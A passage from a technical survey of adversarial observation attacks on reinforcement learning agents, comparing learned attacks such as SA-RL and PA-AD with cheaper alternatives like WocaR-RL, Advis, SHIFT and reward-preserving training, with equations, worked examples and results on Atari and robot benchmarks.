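In 2025, Huang, Jin and colleagues reran SA-RL, which they called OPTIMAL, on images with a budget of 8/255, more than 150 times the budget in Sun and colleagues' Pong experiment. They trained SA-RL for 2 million environment steps to attack Atari agents that had been trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. It lowered the agent's score from 21 to 18 in Pong, from 34 to 32 in Freeway and from 8,858 to 7,400 in Alien. MaxDiff, which needs no training, lowered the scores further, to 15, 21 and 3,364. So the larger budget did not make SA-RL a strong attack, at least with this much training.

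SA-RL did better on robot tasks with image observations. After 4 million steps, it had lowered the victim's return from 859 to 272 on Cheetah Run, from 944 to 631 on Walker Walk and from 871 to 593 on Reacher Hard. An image in these tasks has 21,168 numbers, not many fewer than an Atari input, but the robots' actions are continuous. This suggests that discrete actions are a large part of why SA-RL struggles in Atari games, although the robot experiments also had twice as many steps and different victims. The paper's main tables also don't compare SA-RL with random noise, so some of the damage may have come from noise alone.

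This comparison also came from researchers with a rival method, SEBA. Their results are still evidence that an adversary can learn to attack through pixels without the victim's gradients. Like SA-RL, SEBA doesn't use those gradients, and it produces perturbations of the same size. With only 80,000 environment steps, it lowered the scores to 3 in Pong, 10 in Freeway and 982 in Alien. In the robot experiments, SA-RL used the same image generator as SEBA, so network architecture can't explain the gap there. SEBA trains a second network to predict the victim's return from the altered image and the action, then uses that network's gradients to improve the generator, whereas SA-RL relies on random trials.

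He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that learned attacks can work on Atari screens, although they did not test SA-RL. One of their baselines, AdvRL-GAN, trains an image generator with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm similar to PPO. In Breakout, it cut a DQN agent's score from 356 to 32 when the attackers had full access to the agent, and to 41 when they had to use a substitute for it. AdvRL-GAN changes a hidden representation of the image, which may give it a much smaller space to search than SA-RL has.

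We can only guess how much training SA-RL would need on an Atari game. Sun and colleagues used 5 million steps for Ant. If the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the number of outputs, an Atari input would need about 1.3 billion. At the speed of the Ant runs, training one adversary against one victim would then take over seven weeks on one graphics card. The number of steps could be lower, because neighbouring pixels often need similar changes. It could also be far higher in a game like Pong, where nearly all of the adversary's early attempts have no effect.

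## How much does it help to search over the victim's actions instead of its observations?

An adversary attacking a Pong agent has to set 28,224 numbers at every step, but the agent can respond with only one of six actions. Two false images that lead to the same action have the same effect on the game. PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this fact to shrink the part of the attack that has to be learned. Its director learns by reinforcement learning which action to make the victim take, and its actor uses the victim's network to compute an image that produces that action. No Atari game has more than 18 actions, so the director has far fewer options than SA-RL's adversary.

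### The policies within reach

Sun and colleagues collect all the policies $\pi_h$ that some adversary $h$ within the budget can make the victim follow:

$$\mathcal B_\epsilon^H(\pi)=\{\pi_h : h\in H_\epsilon\}$$

In the two-decision example, this reachable set contains every policy that picks $a_1$ with probability between 0.1 and 0.9 in $s_1$ and between 0.5 and 1 in $s_2$. The adversary chooses separately in each state, so any combination of these probabilities is possible. If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the reachable set in each state is a list of actions. In Pong, the list has one to six actions.

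An optimal adversary is any $h$ whose $\pi_h$ has the lowest value in the reachable set. The value of a given policy depends only on the environment, so the victim's network matters only because it determines which policies are reachable. Mapping the whole set would mean solving the perturbation problem in every state, so PA-AD instead tests one direction at a time, in the states that come up during training.

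### Why the search can keep to the boundary

Suppose we hold the victim's behavior fixed everywhere except in one state $s$, where we slide its action distribution along a straight line from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the way along. Write $A(\alpha)$ for the discounted reward the victim expects between leaving $s$ and next returning to it, and $B(\alpha)$ for the expected discount factor at the moment of return, counted as zero if it never returns. Then $V(s)=A(\alpha)+B(\alpha)V(s)$, so

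$$V(s)=\frac{A(\alpha)}{1-B(\alpha)}.$$

$A$ and $B$ are averages over the victim's action in $s$, so both are linear in $\alpha$. A ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator always rises, always falls or stays constant. The value of every other state is a fixed amount plus a non-negative multiple of $V(s)$, so it never falls when $V(s)$ rises.

For example, suppose that staying in $s$ gives a reward of 1, leaving gives 0 and ends the episode, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the victim stays with probability $p$, the value is $p/(1-0.9p)$, which is 0.11 at $p=0.1$, 0.91 at $p=0.5$ and 4.74 at $p=0.9$. The value is strongly nonlinear in $p$, but it always increases with $p$.

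Suppose an optimal adversary moves the victim's distribution in some state less far along a line than its budget allows. Because the adversary is optimal, leaving that state alone would not have given the victim a lower value. The value therefore doesn't rise between the start of the line and the point the adversary chose, so it can't rise beyond that point either. The adversary can therefore move the distribution as far as the budget allows without raising the victim's value.

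Theorem 4 of the paper states that the outermost boundary of the reachable set always contains an optimal policy. The printed definition of the boundary leaves out policies that don't change the victim's behavior in some state, although leaving the behavior unchanged is sometimes the only optimal choice. This omission is harmless because in such a state there is always some direction in which the adversary cannot move the victim at all, and the director can pick that direction.

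The theorem specifies how far the adversary should push, but not in which direction. Sun and colleagues compared four attacks on a problem with two states and three actions, where each attack could shift the victim's action probabilities in one state by up to a fixed distance. MinBest, MaxWorst, MaxDiff and PA-AD all reached the boundary, but only PA-AD found the point with the lowest value for the victim.

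### The director and the actor

The director's problem is the same as the adversary's decision process, except that the director chooses an instruction $d$ instead of an observation, and the actor $g$ turns it into the false observation $g(d,s)$. The transition probabilities and rewards are as before, with $g(d,s)$ in place of $\tilde s$.

For a victim that always takes its highest-scoring action, the instruction is a target action $\hat a$. The actor then has to solve the one-step problem described earlier, of finding the observation that maximizes the score of $\hat a$ minus the highest score among the other actions.

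If the victim draws its actions at random, the instruction is a list of numbers, one per action, that says which probabilities should rise and which should fall. The numbers add up to zero because probabilities always add up to one. The actor then moves the victim's distribution as far as it can in exactly that direction:

$$g(d,s)\in\arg\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\ \text{pointing along}\ d$$

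Robots have continuous actions, such as the forces at their joints. The director outputs a target action $\hat a$, and the actor minimises $\|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|$, the distance between the target and the victim's action. If the victim adds random noise to its actions, the actor can apply the same formula to the average action. Because the director outputs an action instead of an observation, it outputs only 8 numbers for Ant and 3 for Hopper, whereas SA-RL outputs 111 and 11.

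The boundary theorem doesn't help with continuous actions, because the value is monotonic in the probability of an action but not in the action itself. For example, pushing a joint harder may do less damage than pushing it moderately. The method can still be optimal because the director can specify any reachable action exactly, including one in the interior of the reachable set.

PA-AD resembles the planned attack by Qiaoben and colleagues, which also trains an agent to play badly and then steers the victim towards that agent's choices. The main difference is that PA-AD's director trains with the actor in place, so it learns from the victim's real responses, while Qiaoben and colleagues train their agent without regard to what the victim can be made to do.

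### One step with three actions

Suppose a victim observes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and can move left, stay or move right. It scores these actions as $1.4-x_2$, $0.7+x_1$ and $3x_2-0.5$, and takes the one with the highest score. The true observation is $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and the budget is 0.1.

| Observation shown | Left | Stay | Right | Victim's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True observation, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Stay |
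| Best attempt at "left", (0.4, 0.4) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | Stay |
| Best attempt at "right", (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Right |

One training step works as follows:

1. The director reads the true observation. It is untrained, so it gives each target a probability of one third, and it happens to draw "right".
2. The actor computes how the lead of "right" over "stay" depends on the inputs. The gradient is −1 for $x_1$ and +3 for $x_2$, so it lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by the full budget.
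3. The victim sees $(0.4,\,0.6)$ and moves right.
4. The environment returns a reward of 0 and a new state $s'$.
5. The director currently estimates that the victim will collect 5 from $s$ and 2 from $s'$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the advantage of its choice is $5-(0+0.9\times2)=3.2$. A simple policy-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of "right" from 33% to 41%.

The move did not lower the victim's immediate reward, but the director still learned to repeat it because it left the victim in a worse position. If the director had drawn "left", which is out of reach, the victim would have stayed put and the update would have reflected the result of staying.

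The director never had to learn that $x_1$ should go down and $x_2$ up, which SA-RL would have to discover by trial.

If the same victim sampled its actions from the softmax of its scores, the false observation $(0.4,\,0.6)$ would change the three action probabilities from 29%, 39% and 32% to 25%, 34% and 41%. The instruction that produces this change is the direction $(-0.43,\,-0.57,\,1)$.

### What the optimality theorem leaves out

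Theorem 7 states that an optimal director, combined with the actor, is an optimal adversary for any environment, victim and budget. Unlike the four step-by-step attacks, PA-AD therefore has an optimal formulation in the sense described earlier. If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the proof is short. The actor can produce any reachable action the director names, so the director has the same choices as an adversary that picks observations directly. For a random victim, the proof also needs the boundary theorem.

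SA-RL's formulation is also optimal. The theorem shows that solving PA-AD's training problem would give the optimal adversary, but it doesn't show that PA-AD will solve that problem or how many training steps it needs.

The theorem also assumes that the actor always finds the best observation. When the victim is a neural network, this requires solving the NP-complete problem of finding a single perturbation. In the two-ReLU network described earlier, gradient search missed an observation that would have produced the target action. A director trained with that actor would never get the target action from the victim, so it would learn to stop choosing that target. PA-AD thus makes the learning problem much smaller, but moves part of the difficulty into the actor. SA-RL doesn't depend on a separate solver, since its network can in principle output any observation within the budget.

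For random victims, the actor's problem is harder still, because very few observations move the probabilities in exactly the requested direction. In practice Sun and colleagues drop this requirement and maximise

$$\|\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s)\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\tilde s)-\pi(s),\,d\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for a change in exactly the right direction and $\lambda$ is usually 1. This objective can prefer a large change in roughly the right direction to a small one in exactly the right direction. A change of size 0.5 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 1.1, while a change of size 0.08 with a cosine of 1 scores 1.08. The optimality proof no longer applies.

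Sun and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5, and the victim's score changed little. It stayed between −20 and −18 in Pong and between −2,597 and −2,239 in Ant. This suggests that the attack doesn't need careful tuning of $\lambda$, but the test doesn't show that the relaxation is harmless, since every version used it.

The test on Ant also raises a question about which version of PA-AD the robot experiments used. The paper says that they used the version with a target action, which has no $\lambda$. But with $\lambda=1$, the test gives exactly the same averages and standard deviations for Ant and Walker2d as the paper's main results. Andam and colleagues likewise write that the original work used the relaxed objective for continuous actions, although it had recommended that objective for discrete ones. The robot results therefore probably come from an actor that pushes the victim's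 action as far as possible in the requested direction, and no theorem covers that actor. The scores are still valid evidence of the damage done.

Finally, the director may not learn the best policy. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD and SA-RL with 216 combinations of settings, such as learning rates. About a tenth of the PA-AD runs cut the victim's return to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth cut it to between 1,000 and 2,000. The other runs, about four in five, left it above 2,000. SA-RL did much worse. Only one of its 216 runs cut the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the return without an attack.

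### Results on ordinary agents, 2021–22

Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD on the same seven DQN agents and six A2C agents as SA-RL, and gave both attacks the same amount of training. Each score is based on 1,000 games. The "best step-by-step attack" in the table is the strongest of up to four step-by-step attacks.

| Victim and game | Budget | No attack | Best step-by-step attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
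| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 46 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | −13 |
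| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 940 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 134 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 5,410 | 2,773 |

The victim's average reward was lowest under PA-AD in all 13 cases, and much higher under SA-RL in every one. All but one of the budgets are smaller than one brightness level.

PA-AD's large advantage in Pong and Boxing must come from its choice of target, because MinBest and PA-AD's actor both used FGSM as their one-step solver. MinBest left the DQN agent with a score of −10 in Pong and 53 in Boxing, compared with −21 and 19 under PA-AD. In Seaquest and Freeway, however, 5 million frames of training gained little over a step-by-step attack that needs no training.

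The 1,000 games per score average out luck within the games, but they don't measure luck in training. A second director trained against the same victim could turn out stronger or weaker, which matters most for small gaps such as the two points in A2C Pong.

The next table sets PA-AD's scores beside SA-RL's for the four ordinary PPO robot agents, with the same budgets and 50 episodes per score:

| Robot | Budget | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
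|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD was stronger than SA-RL on three of the four robots, with by far the largest margin on Ant, which has the largest observation. Each PA-AD score comes from the strongest of 50 trained adversaries. SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, so PA-AD had not found the optimal adversary there, even though its formulation is optimal.

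The size of the search can't be the only reason for PA-AD's advantage. Hopper's observation is already small, yet PA-AD left the agent only a quarter of the return that SA-RL did. Sun and colleagues also point out that PA-AD starts from a much stronger attack. SA-RL starts from random noise, which left the Ant agent a return of 5,261. PA-AD's untrained director chooses arbitrary changes, but the actor makes each one as large as it can, so the attack behaves like MaxDiff, which left Ant 1,759. Averaged over ten training runs on Ant, PA-AD began with a much lower victim return than SA-RL and improved faster.

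PA-AD also took less time to train than SA-RL on the same type of graphics card. Training for 5 million steps on Ant took 3.76 hours with PA-AD and 4.88 with SA-RL. Training for 2 million steps took 1.46 and 1.92 hours on Walker2d, and 1.40 and 1.76 hours on HalfCheetah. The saving was between 20% and 24% on all three robots, although Sun and colleagues single out Ant as the case with the largest benefit. A smaller output layer makes each step slightly faster, but an evaluator saves more by needing fewer steps and fewer attempts to find a strong attack.

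The director still has to learn by attacking the victim in the environment. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that methods that alternate between training an agent and a learned adversary, including PA-AD, need twice as many interactions with the environment.

### When the advantage shrinks

PA-AD helps most when the victim has many inputs and few actions. A recommendation system might instead pick one of 10,000 products from 20 numbers about a customer. SA-RL would then have to output only 20 numbers, while PA-AD's director would have to choose among 10,000 targets, most of them probably out of reach. Sun and colleagues recommend SA-RL in such cases. When the observation and action spaces are similar in size, PA-AD may need slightly more computation per step because of the actor's extra calculation. That calculation needs more computation still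 if FGSM is too weak and the actor has to use PGD.

The actor needs the victim's gradients, so PA-AD is a white-box attack. An attacker without access to the victim needs a substitute. In an example by He and colleagues, a DQN agent substitutes for an unknown PPO agent in CartPole. The optimality theorem then no longer applies, because the real victim may respond differently. SA-RL needs no substitute. Sun and colleagues argue that PA-AD's need for gradients restricts malicious attackers more than it restricts owners, who have full access to their own agents.

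PA-AD's basic premise also fails for victims with memory. Two false images may lead a recurrent network to the same action now but leave it in different hidden states, which can lead to different actions later. A director that specifies only the next action cannot choose between those states.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacked such a victim, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and carries a summary of past images from step to step. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 24/255, about 470 times the budget in the DQN Pong experiment. In the robot task Walker Walk, CIVA lowered the return by 26% from 952, more than PA-AD and the other baselines did. It follows the gradient of the victim's value estimate and restricts its perturbations to 32 fixed patterns extracted from earlier attacks on the same victim.

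This comparison probably understates how effective PA-AD is. The rules let each method prepare only on episodes without an attack, and optimise only quantities that it could compute from the victim's network. PA-AD's original director learns from the rewards in attacked episodes, which these rules exclude, so the experiment doesn't show how much a fully trained director could harm DreamerV3's performance.

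### PA-AD as a baseline in later work

Huang and colleagues, who developed SEBA, wrote in 2025 that PA-AD and similar attacks on agents that see images were limited to Atari games with discrete actions. This describes the experiments up to then, but PA-AD already had a version for continuous actions.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests PA-AD against a Freeway agent with a defence that tries to remove perturbations before the agent acts. With a budget of 15/255, PA-AD changed the agent's action in 10% of steps, while a PGD attack changed it in 3%. Both left the agent with a score of 29, so the director's choice of targets lowered the score no further than PGD did. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, reduced the score to about 11, but it redraws the scene and doesn't have to keep each pixel within 15/255 of its true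 value. Its success therefore doesn't show that PA-AD missed the optimal adversary for that budget.

The most direct check on the 2021 results comes from Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They ran both learned attacks on ordinary PPO agents for the same four robots, with the same budgets, and averaged over 50 episodes:

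| Robot | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −1,398 | −3,107 |

PA-AD again did far more damage than SA-RL on Ant, and SA-RL again did more on HalfCheetah. The stronger attack on Walker2d was also the same as before, although SA-RL's returns there varied so much between episodes that the difference could be due to chance. On Hopper, SA-RL was now the stronger of the two, and PA-AD was weaker than even Robust Sarsa, which left the agent with a return of 756. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the victims were different agents from those of 2021. But an evaluator who had tested this Hopper agent with PA-AD alone would have reported a return ten times as high as its return under SA-RL.

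## What other methods lower the cost, and what do they give up?

SA-RL and PA-AD learn by attacking the victim in the environment, usually for millions of steps per adversary, and an evaluator has to train many adversaries to find a strong one. Several other methods need much less of this training, or none, but they give up some generality or the guarantee that a perfect solution would be the optimal adversary.

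### Working with features instead of pixels

PA-AD shrinks the search by choosing among the victim's actions. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, shrank it by describing the observation with fewer numbers. A frame of Pong has 7,056 pixels, but four numbers are enough to give the positions of the ball and the two paddles. An edge-detecting filter finds these objects in the image. At each step, the adversary may move one of the four coordinates by one pixel in either direction. An ordinary DQN can learn which of these eight changes to make. After 500 training games, the attack had lowered the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum.

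The designer has to know which features matter and how to turn altered features back into an image. In a conference presentation of their work, Russo and Proutiere (2021) called feature extraction the best solution computationally, but noted that rebuilding the image is not trivial. It is easy to redraw a Pong paddle one pixel higher, but much harder to move a cyclist in camera footage.

The attack is also, at best, optimal only among one-pixel moves. The paper equates such a move with a budget of 0.013 in Euclidean distance. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is much larger, because a pixel at the edge of a paddle changes from background brightness to paddle brightness. Even among one-pixel moves, the adversary may miss the best attack, because the four positions leave out the ball's velocity, though the paper says they fully represent the state. Using features loses nothing in the linear problems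 from *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*.

Where features are hard to find, Russo and Proutiere train an adversary that outputs the whole observation, as SA-RL does, but they make training more efficient in two ways. If the victim always responds to a given observation with the same action, the adversary's value network can take that action as input instead of the false observation, which helps most when observations are large and actions few. The adversary can also explore partly along the victim's gradient instead of purely at random. In MountainCar, where the victim scored −103 without an attack, an adversary that explored at random lowered the score to −163, and one that used the gradient lowered it to −174. Russo and Proutiere warn that the improvement depends heavily on the settings.

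They also reduced training by using one adversary per environment, trained at a single budget and against a single victim, and then testing it at other budgets and on other victims. The optimal adversary depends on both the budget and the victim, so this can understate the possible damage. In MountainCar, the adversary worsened the return by 50% for the DQN agent it had trained against, but by only 28.5% on average across three DQN agents.

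### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) designed WocaR-RL to make agents robust with less computation than training the agent and a learned adversary in turns. The method, described in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, estimates the worst-case return from data that the victim's training has already produced.

The method assumes that the victim always takes one definite action. Its starting point is the set of actions that an adversary could cause in state $s$:

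$$\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)=\{a:\ \pi(\tilde s)=a\ \text{for some}\ \tilde s\ \text{within}\ \epsilon\ \text{of}\ s\}$$

The worst-attack Bellman operator $\underline{\mathcal T}$ then updates a table of action values $Q$:

$$(\underline{\mathcal T}Q)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')$$

As in exact planning, repeated updates converge to a single function $\underline Q$. $\underline Q(s,a)$ is the victim's return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the optimal adversary attacks from the next step on. The worst-case return from $s$ is the smallest $\underline Q(s,a)$ among the actions in $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)$. The only difference from the earlier Bellman equation is that the minimum is over actions instead of observations.

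With the equation in this form, a network can learn $\underline Q$ from steps recorded without an attack, because what happens after the victim takes action $a$ in state $s$ doesn't depend on whether an adversary caused the action. Training matches each estimate to the reward plus the discounted minimum estimate for the next state.

### How output bounds supply the possible actions

Finding $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)$ exactly would mean solving the NP-complete perturbation problem for every action. Liang and colleagues instead bound the network's outputs. They start with the range of each input, from $s_i-\epsilon$ to $s_i+\epsilon$, and calculate lower and upper bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. This takes only a constant factor more computation than running the network once. An action counts as possible if the upper bound on its score exceeds the lower bound on every other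 action's score.

The three-action victim from the PA-AD example scores left as $1.4-x_2$, stay as $0.7+x_1$ and right as $3x_2-0.5$. At $(0.5,0.5)$ with a budget of 0.1, left scores between 0.8 and 1.0, stay between 1.1 and 1.3, and right between 0.7 and 1.3. Left's highest score is below stay's lowest, so these ranges give the correct set of possible actions, stay and right.

The bounds can also include actions that the adversary cannot make the agent take. Suppose one action scores $x+1$ and another $x+0.9$, with $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Their ranges, 1.4 to 1.6 and 1.3 to 1.5, overlap, so the method counts both actions as possible. But the first action always scores 0.1 higher. The method misses this because it bounds each score separately, ignoring that both depend on the same $x$.

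Loose bounds add actions to the set, which can only lower the minimum value over it, so they make the estimate too pessimistic. If the extra actions lower the minimum in each state by at most $d$, the total error can reach $d/(1-\gamma)$, or $100d$ with $\gamma=0.99$. An estimate from an attack errs by being too optimistic instead.

But only an exact solution with these larger sets is guaranteed to lie below the worst-case return. WocaR-RL trains a network to approximate that solution, and the network may be wrong in either direction, especially in states that the victim rarely visits unless it is attacked. With continuous actions, the method also searches for the minimum by gradient descent, which can miss it. Liang and colleagues compared the estimate with the return under PA-AD on Walker2d and Ant. The two followed the same trend during training, but on different scales, because the training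 procedure rescales rewards. The estimate therefore shows whether an agent is becoming more robust, but an evaluator can't read a worst-case return from it. It also produces no attack that someone else could run to check it. (An earlier measure, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, needs new runs in the environment.)

WocaR-RL needed half as many steps as training with a learned adversary on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. It also cut training time by about half on the three smaller robots and by 32% on Ant.

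It is less clear how robust the resulting agents are. Under the strongest attack that Liang and colleagues tried, the agents scored 4,269 on HalfCheetah, 2,390 on Hopper and 2,722 on Walker2d. When Andam and colleagues reran the method in 2026, the agents scored −89, 596 and 185. The cause of the gap is uncertain because Andam and colleagues, who were also promoting a rival method, wrote their own version of the code, used a simpler network and a newer simulator, and tested far more attackers.

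### Reweighting episodes that already exist

That rival method, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), does without the extra value network. It takes episodes recorded without an attack and gives more weight to those that an attack would make more likely. If $\pi$ is the policy that produced the episodes and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the victim's policy under attack, the weight of an episode is

$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

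and the average of $\rho$ times the return estimates the return under attack. To construct $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, Advis uses the same kind of output bounds as WocaR-RL. It gives each action that turned out better than expected the lowest probability the bounds allow, and each other action the highest.

In both states of the earlier two-decision example, $a_1$ is the better action without an attack, so $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ lowers the probability of $a_1$ from 0.5 to 0.1 in $s_1$ and from 0.9 to 0.5 in $s_2$.

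| Episode | Normal probability | Return | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$ | 0.50 | 5 | 1.8 |
| $a_1$, then $a_1$ | 0.45 | 10 | 0.11 |
| $a_1$, then $a_2$ | 0.05 | −10 | 1.0 |

The weighted average is 4.5, the same as the return under MinQ, while the true worst case is 0.5. Andam and colleagues describe the method as estimating worst-case performance over the long term, and the weights do follow an attack through a whole episode. But the weights are based on each action's value in unattacked play, so the attack, like the step-by-step attacks, ignores how later attacks change that value. With more than two actions, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ may also combine probabilities that no single false observation could produce. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case return.

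Long episodes cause a further problem because each weight is a product of the ratios at every step. If every ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is about 13,800, and if every ratio is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few episodes can then dominate the average. Andam and colleagues reduce this effect by raising the budget gradually during training, capping or normalising the weights, and using short stretches of each episode. Short stretches make the estimate more stable but hide damage that takes longer to appear.

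Advis is cheap. With similar batch sizes, training on HalfCheetah took 1.4 times as long as ordinary PPO, compared with 2.1 times for WocaR-RL and 3.9 times for training in turns with PA-AD. The table shows how the agents did under the strongest of the learned attacks:

| Robot | Advis, no attack | Advis, strongest attack | Best other method, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 | 4,111 | 4,028 |
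| Hopper | 2,600 | 1,569 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 | 2,155 | 1,624 |

Advis came first on all three robots, though its lead on HalfCheetah is small compared with the spread of the results. Without an attack, its agents did worse than most of the others on Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper, the five other methods scored between 3,106 and 3,555. These results show that a rough estimate of the worst case can be good enough for training. Andam and colleagues still had to train thousands of attackers to evaluate the agents.

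### Redrawing the scene

SHIFT, the attack that redraws what the victim sees, drops the limit on how much each pixel may change. Its inventors, Sun and colleagues (a different group from PA-AD's inventors), use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in stages. They train it to draw the next frame of a game from the preceding frames and actions. During an attack, they adjust each stage to lower $Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(\tilde s))$, the true value of the action that the false frame would cause. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, reproduces strange images badly, so the attack also tries to reduce this network's error to help keep the picture realistic.

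SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history, and in a driving simulator it removed the pedestrians and bicycles from a crosswalk. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the victim has already seen. In the simulator it made the car appear to have passed the crosswalk when it hadn't. An ordinary DQN driver scored 40.3 without an attack, 9.8 under SHIFT-O and 6.2 under SHIFT-I.

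The attacker trains one diffusion model per environment and can use it against any number of victims, without using reinforcement learning for the attack. But the attacker needs the victim's policy and action values during the attack and must generate a new image each time it interferes.

SHIFT is not optimal even among attacks that use realistic images. Like MinQ, it uses action values that assume the attack will stop after the current step. Its results in Freeway also suggest this, because an optimal adversary would never become weaker when allowed to steer more frames. SHIFT-I left an ordinary DQN agent with 12.2 points when it steered every frame towards a harmful action, but only 6.2 when it steered a quarter of them and continued the false history in between. The same happened with two agents that use diffusion models as a defence.

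### Why an optimal attack for one set may be useless for another

If one set of allowed perturbations contains another, its worst-case return can't be higher than the smaller set's. If neither contains the other, either can have the lower worst-case return.

An agent's worst case under small pixel changes can't be inferred from its worst case under realistic redrawing, such as moving the ball in Pong, or vice versa. For example, a Pong agent that rounds every pixel to black or white before it acts is unaffected by changes of 1/255 if all the pixels are well away from the rounding threshold, but it will chase a ball drawn in the wrong place. Another agent might play well unless one particular background pixel is a single level too bright, in which case it freezes. An adversary limited to changes of 1/255 can beat this second agent every time, but one that only moves the ball and never changes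 that pixel can't exploit the flaw.

An evaluator should choose the set of allowed changes to match the threat. Small, independent changes to each number suit a sensor with a known maximum error, while redrawn scenes suit an attacker who controls the video feed. The set of allowed redrawn scenes is harder to define precisely. Sun and colleagues call an image realistic if it lies within a fixed distance of some state the environment can reach. Nobody can list those states for a complex game, so Sun and colleagues use the second network's error as a stand-in. Without a precisely defined set, nobody can prove that an attack is the strongest one in it.

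### When the strongest attack is the wrong one to train against

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, question whether an agent in training should face the strongest attack. Their example is a narrow bridge on the only route to a goal. If the adversary hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, the agent cannot cross, so it never receives the reward it needs to learn. On open ground, where mistakes are easy to correct, the same attack would do little harm and might teach the agent to cope with bad observations.

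Their solution is to limit the harm at each point. An attack $\xi$ is $\alpha$-reward-preserving for a state $s$ and action $a$ if

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q^*_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Each $Q^*$ is the return of the best possible agent for one of three conditions: attack $\xi$, the worst attack or no attack. If the best agent could earn 10 without an attack and −10 under the worst one, then with $\alpha=0.6$ the best agent under attack $\xi$ must still be able to earn at least 2. These returns are for agents that have adapted to the attack, unlike the worst-case return of a fixed victim, which cannot adapt.

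The best possible agents are unknown in large problems, so the method substitutes a slowly updated copy of the agent being trained. A standard gradient attack chooses the direction of each perturbation, and a learned value function estimates the return at 40 candidate sizes. The largest size that preserves enough reward sets the typical size of the attack.

The evidence comes mainly from HalfCheetah, where Schott and colleagues took a trained agent and trained it under attack for another 30 million steps. Agents with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 scored well across a wide range of attack sizes, and $\alpha=0.6$ worked best. That agent outscored agents trained with a fixed or uniformly random attack size, both without an attack and at every attack size.

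The result supports adjusting the size of the attack to the situation. The main experiments trained agents against a one-step gradient attack similar to MinQ, so they don't show that training against the optimal adversary works badly. They also covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting. The best results came from letting some perturbations reach as high as 0.5, above the normal maximum of 0.3, so occasional severe attacks seem to help.

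The argument for reward-preserving attacks doesn't apply to evaluation, because a trained victim is no longer learning and has no reward signal to protect. These attacks become weaker where a strong attack would do the most damage, so at the bridge they could miss the fall that an evaluator needs to know about. A very low worst-case return may still mean that the budget is too large for any agent to succeed. An evaluator can check this by training another agent under the same attack and measuring how much reward it can recover.

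| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Optimal formulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based attack | The environment and knowledge of the task; not the victim's network | Building the features and training an adversary | Only for the chosen feature changes, and only if the features capture the full state |
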